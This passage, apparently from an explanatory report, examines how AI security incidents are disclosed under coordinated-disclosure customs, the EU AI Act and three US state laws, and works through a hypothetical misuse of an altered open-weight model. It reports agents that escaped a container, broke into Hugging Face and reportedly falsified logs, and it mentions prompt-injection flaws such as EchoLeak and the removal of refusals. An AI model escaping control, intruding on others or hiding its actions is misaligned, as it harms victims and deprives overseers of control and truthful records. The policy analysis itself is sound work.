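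A company can share some evidence privately before it knows whom to blame. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, both companies were already dealing with the same attack, OpenAI as its source and Hugging Face as its target. If Hugging Face had by then found the name of OpenAI's server in its logs, telling OpenAI could have revealed the connection three days earlier. OpenAI might then have stopped its tests before 19 July, when agents broke out of a container and spread through its research systems. In August OpenAI said it would define more clearly who decides how to notify affected companies. Dubach recommends that whoever is in charge of an incident also have a tested way of reaching those companies.

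## What do laws and professional norms require when another company's model is involved?

People who find a flaw in another company's software customarily report it privately and give the company time to release a fix. This works well for the programs around an AI model but less well for the model itself, because nobody can repair every copy of published weights. Laws on AI incidents place reporting duties mainly on the company that trained the model, and the reports go to governments. If criminals use an altered copy of a published model to break into a company, there may be no one required to tell the developer or the public which model they used.

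### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder sends the software's maintainer a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. They agree on a publication date, the maintainer prepares a fix, and they publish the flaw and the fix together. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme gives the flaw a public identifier, which security teams can use to check whether they run an affected version.

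A disclosure deadline discourages the maintainer from delaying indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, normally allows 90 days and then publishes the details even if no fix exists. When a flaw affects many companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and arrange a common disclosure date. These practices are mostly customs, although a contract or the rules of a reward programme can bind a particular finder.

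The same procedure works when an AI model finds or exploits a flaw in ordinary software. OpenAI told JFrog about the Artifactory flaws that OpenAI's agents had used, and Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw that GLM-5.3 had found in Firefox. JFrog and Mozilla both released fixes. Mozilla could have fixed Firefox without knowing which model had found the flaw.

Reporting a flaw to the software's maintainer doesn't warn people whom an attacker has already harmed. JFrog needed to know how the Artifactory flaws worked, and OpenAI could explain that weeks before it knew that Hugging Face was a victim. Hugging Face needed to know who had stolen its credentials.

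### Flaws that no patch removes

The custom of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days suits jailbreaks of hosted models fairly well, because it gives the provider time to block them. It protects very little when the model is open-weight, since old copies stay vulnerable and anyone can remove the refusals anyway.

Private notice is more useful when the flaw harms the person running the model. Suppose a researcher finds a hidden instruction that hijacks any agent built on GLM-5.2 when the agent reads it in an email. Companies that use the model would want to filter such emails or install a corrected version, but Z.ai doesn't know who they all are. Altered and compressed copies under other names may have the same flaw, so an ordinary list of affected versions would miss many of them.

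One attack may also work on many providers' models, as altered images did in the tests by Nie and colleagues. If a finder tells only one provider, and that provider fixes its model and publishes the method, attackers may use the method against the others. Telling every provider, however, increases the risk of a leak. If each of ten providers had an independent 3% chance of leaking the method early, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

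A fix to a model is also harder to confirm than a fix to a program, because a slightly reworded jailbreak may still work after the provider blocks the original.

Public identifiers still suit some AI flaws. In June 2025 Microsoft published a CVE identifier for EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden instructions in an email make its Copilot assistant leak data. EchoLeak affected one company's product, and Microsoft could fix it on its own servers. An identifier is less suited to a general tendency to comply with cleverly worded requests, because it is difficult to say which products the identifier should cover or when the problem is fixed.

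### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for disclosing flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would follow agreed rules while testing and report each flaw on a standard form that identifies the affected system and explains how to reproduce the problem. Providers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. New infrastructure would send each report to every company it might concern.

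The proposal defines a flaw broadly, so it would cover problems that ordinary security programmes might reject. For example, Hugging Face could have used the same form to report that hosted models had refused its defensive work, even though a refusal isn't usually considered a security hole. Sharing reports widely would also suit open-weight models, because a warning could go to the original developer, the hosting companies and the developers of altered versions. It still wouldn't reach people who had downloaded a copy without telling anyone.

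Several voluntary schemes already exist for sharing information about AI security problems. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in January 2025, invites companies to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities to CISA, which can pass the information to other companies and governments. This could help a victim that doesn't know which provider to contact, but no company has to take part.

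The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement gave them a way to warn one another about jailbreaks that affected several hosted models, but it didn't include the Chinese companies that later led in open weights, or ordinary victims of attacks.

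### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this as one of four duties, along with evaluating the models, reducing systemic risks and keeping the models secure. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

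Publishing weights doesn't remove this duty, since the Act's partial exemption for open models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. The EU presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation because of its abilities. Providers of other models have no duty to report incidents under this part of the Act, whether or not the weights are public.

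The Act requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds specific deadlines for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but it gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies. According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that such breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of weights, and that the longest deadline is 15 days. Signatories must also keep reporting until they have resolved the incident.

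Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some systems used in hiring or medicine, have a separate duty to report incidents under Article 73. According to the law firm Freshfields, they report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one for general-purpose models. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may therefore have to report an incident even if the model's developer doesn't.

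### What three American states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require "frontier developers" to report "critical safety incidents". A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury caused by someone accessing, changing or stealing a frontier model's weights without permission; harm resulting from a catastrophic risk; and death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, in a way that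 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical. They cover a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

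California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. Illinois gives them 72 hours, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois Senate Democrats confirm the 72-hour limit for the signed law. New York also allows 72 hours, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that its reporting duty covers all frontier developers, not only the largest.

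| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including open-weight ones | A serious incident; under the Code, this includes serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The provider doesn't have to publish it |
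| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | No; the state publishes anonymised summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The Department of Financial Services | The developer doesn't have to publish it |
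| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority for imminent danger | No; the state prepares anonymised summaries |

California's secrecy rules limit what other companies can learn from incident reports. CalMatters (2025) reports that the state will share the reports with legislators and the governor, but not with people who file public-records requests, and that officials may remove trade secrets before sharing them. The state's annual summary, which starts in 2027, will combine incidents and omit names, so a security team couldn't use it to learn whether a particular open-weight model had been used in attacks like the one it was investigating.

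Victims and researchers can also send reports to the states. California and Illinois must review reports from frontier developers but are not required to review those from the public. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar public channel in New York. A victim could tell the state which model it suspected, but the state might not tell the developer.

### How the thresholds affect open-weight models

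The state laws have no general exemption for open weights. Under the Illinois text, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. However, the trigger for unauthorised changes will rarely apply to a published model, because its licence usually permits changes.

The computing thresholds may leave out more open-weight models. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

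6 × N × D,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. A model with 700 billion weights that used 40 billion for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is below the EU's threshold and about a fourteenth of the states'. The last two figures are illustrative, and reinforcement learning would add to the total. But a model of GLM-5.3's size could be good at building exploits without any state law requiring its developer to report incidents. The EU duty would apply only if the Commission designated the model.

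### Would the July intrusion have counted?

OpenAI's agents caused no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses at Hugging Face, so three of the four triggers in the state laws wouldn't have applied, even though the agents broke into another company without permission.

It is debatable whether the remaining trigger, deception, was met. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability rather than trying to make them deceive it. A regulator would still have to decide whether the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's own controls and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

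The EU code fits the case better because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion. A five-day deadline starting then would have ended on 25 July, a 72-hour deadline on 23 July, and California's on 4 August. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July, before all three dates. A legal duty would have mattered more if OpenAI had preferred to say nothing, although the report would have gone to officials, not the public.

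### Four companies and one break-in

Suppose company A publishes a model's weights, and company B removes the model's refusals and publishes the altered copy. Company C rents out access to that copy. One of C's customers uses it to break into company D, steals 100,000 people's personal data and causes $20 million in damage. A used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, earns over $500 million a year and does business in the EU and all three states, so all four laws apply to it.

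D has clear duties to report the break-in. Under the EU's data protection law, D normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. American states have their own laws on notifying people about stolen data. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. None of these duties requires D to identify the model or tell A, B or C.

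C has the best evidence, since its records may contain the attacker's requests, payment details and internet address. But C didn't train the model, so the state laws don't require it to report the attack. The EU's duty for general-purpose models also doesn't normally cover a company that only hosts one. Cybersecurity laws may require C to report attacks on its own service, but its service worked normally here, and C may not know what its customer did.

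B would also probably have no duty to report. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For A's model, this would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than abliteration needs. Illinois law is slightly less clear, because its computation threshold for a frontier model includes the original training as well as later changes. But B didn't use anything close to 10²⁶ operations itself, so the more natural reading is that it isn't a frontier developer.

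A has no reportable incident under the three state laws because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. Under the EU's rules, A may have to report a serious incident once it learns that its model was involved. The theft of personal data could count as a breach of fundamental rights, and if A has signed the Code, the Code's five-day limit could apply. But A has no record of how C's customers use the model, so it may never learn of anything to report if D doesn't identify the model and nobody tells A.

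| Company | Whom it must tell | Whom it doesn't have to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A, the developer | The EU's AI Office, if it learns of the attack and the incident is serious enough | B, C, D and the three states |
| B, which altered the model | Probably nobody | A, C, D and governments |
| C, the host | Nobody under the four AI laws | A, B, D and AI regulators |
| D, the victim | Data protection authorities, affected people and, for some companies, investors | A, B and C |

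Greater damage wouldn't necessarily change the result. If D lost $2 billion, A would have to report under the state laws only if the model had attacked without meaningful human oversight or evaded control. If a criminal chose the targets and directed the model, the attack might meet neither condition. If a hospital patient died because of the attack, the EU's definition would cover the death, but the state laws might still not apply, because one death is too few for a catastrophic risk and nobody lost control of the model while it was doing what its user wanted.

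The law also doesn't settle whether an altered copy remains one of A's models. The state laws require a developer to report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models. Because the Illinois text accounts for people modifying a published model, there is a good argument that this phrase covers altered copies. A could reply that B created a different model by removing the refusals. A regulator could settle the question by issuing guidance before a serious case arises.

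Penalties differ too. In the Illinois Senate's version, a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers also have to report but don't face this penalty.

D should contact C first, although it has no duty to. C can preserve the records, close the account and check whether the customer attacked anyone else. D could then tell A, which may know about similar attacks, and the site that distributes B's copy, which can remove it, though other copies will remain. A's licence could require C to take some of these steps, but only if its terms also applied to altered copies.

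A legal duty for hosts to report known intrusions would probably fill a larger gap than a stricter deadline for A. It would apply to the company that has the records, whether the model came from A or from a developer abroad. If the duty began only when hosts discovered misuse, they would have a reason not to look for it, so lawmakers would also have to require basic monitoring. Neither requirement would cover people who ran the model on their own machines.

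### When the developer is abroad

If A or C is in China, D can still email the company, but it may not answer, and an American regulator may have little power over it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which confirm the channel but don't specify which incidents would require an alert.

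Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. The attack on D might qualify under Triolo's version if an agent had carried it out, but it might be too small for Chan's.

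Triolo also said that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The American state laws provide only part of this, because a report to California or Illinois doesn't automatically go to the federal government, though the states may pass it on. In the four-company case, the federal government might receive no report from an AI company and would have to learn about the model from D, the police or a security company.

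Once the US government knew about the attack, the channel would help most if C was in China, because China's government could ask C to preserve its records and cut off the customer. If only A was in China, Chinese officials could ask A about the model's known weaknesses or other reported attacks, but A couldn't recall the weights or identify someone using a private copy. An alert could also make a misunderstanding less likely, since an attack with a Chinese model isn't necessarily an attack by China's government.

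The same channel could carry warnings the other way when an American model attacks a Chinese company. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. Governments may find accidents easier to report because neither side needs to accuse the other. A deliberate attack might involve an intelligence agency, whose government would have little reason to give details.

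The channel wasn't yet a working procedure in mid-November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date and didn't explain how officials would handle alerts. Until the governments agree on these details, a victim will probably get a faster answer by contacting the foreign company directly and reporting the attack to the authorities in its own country.
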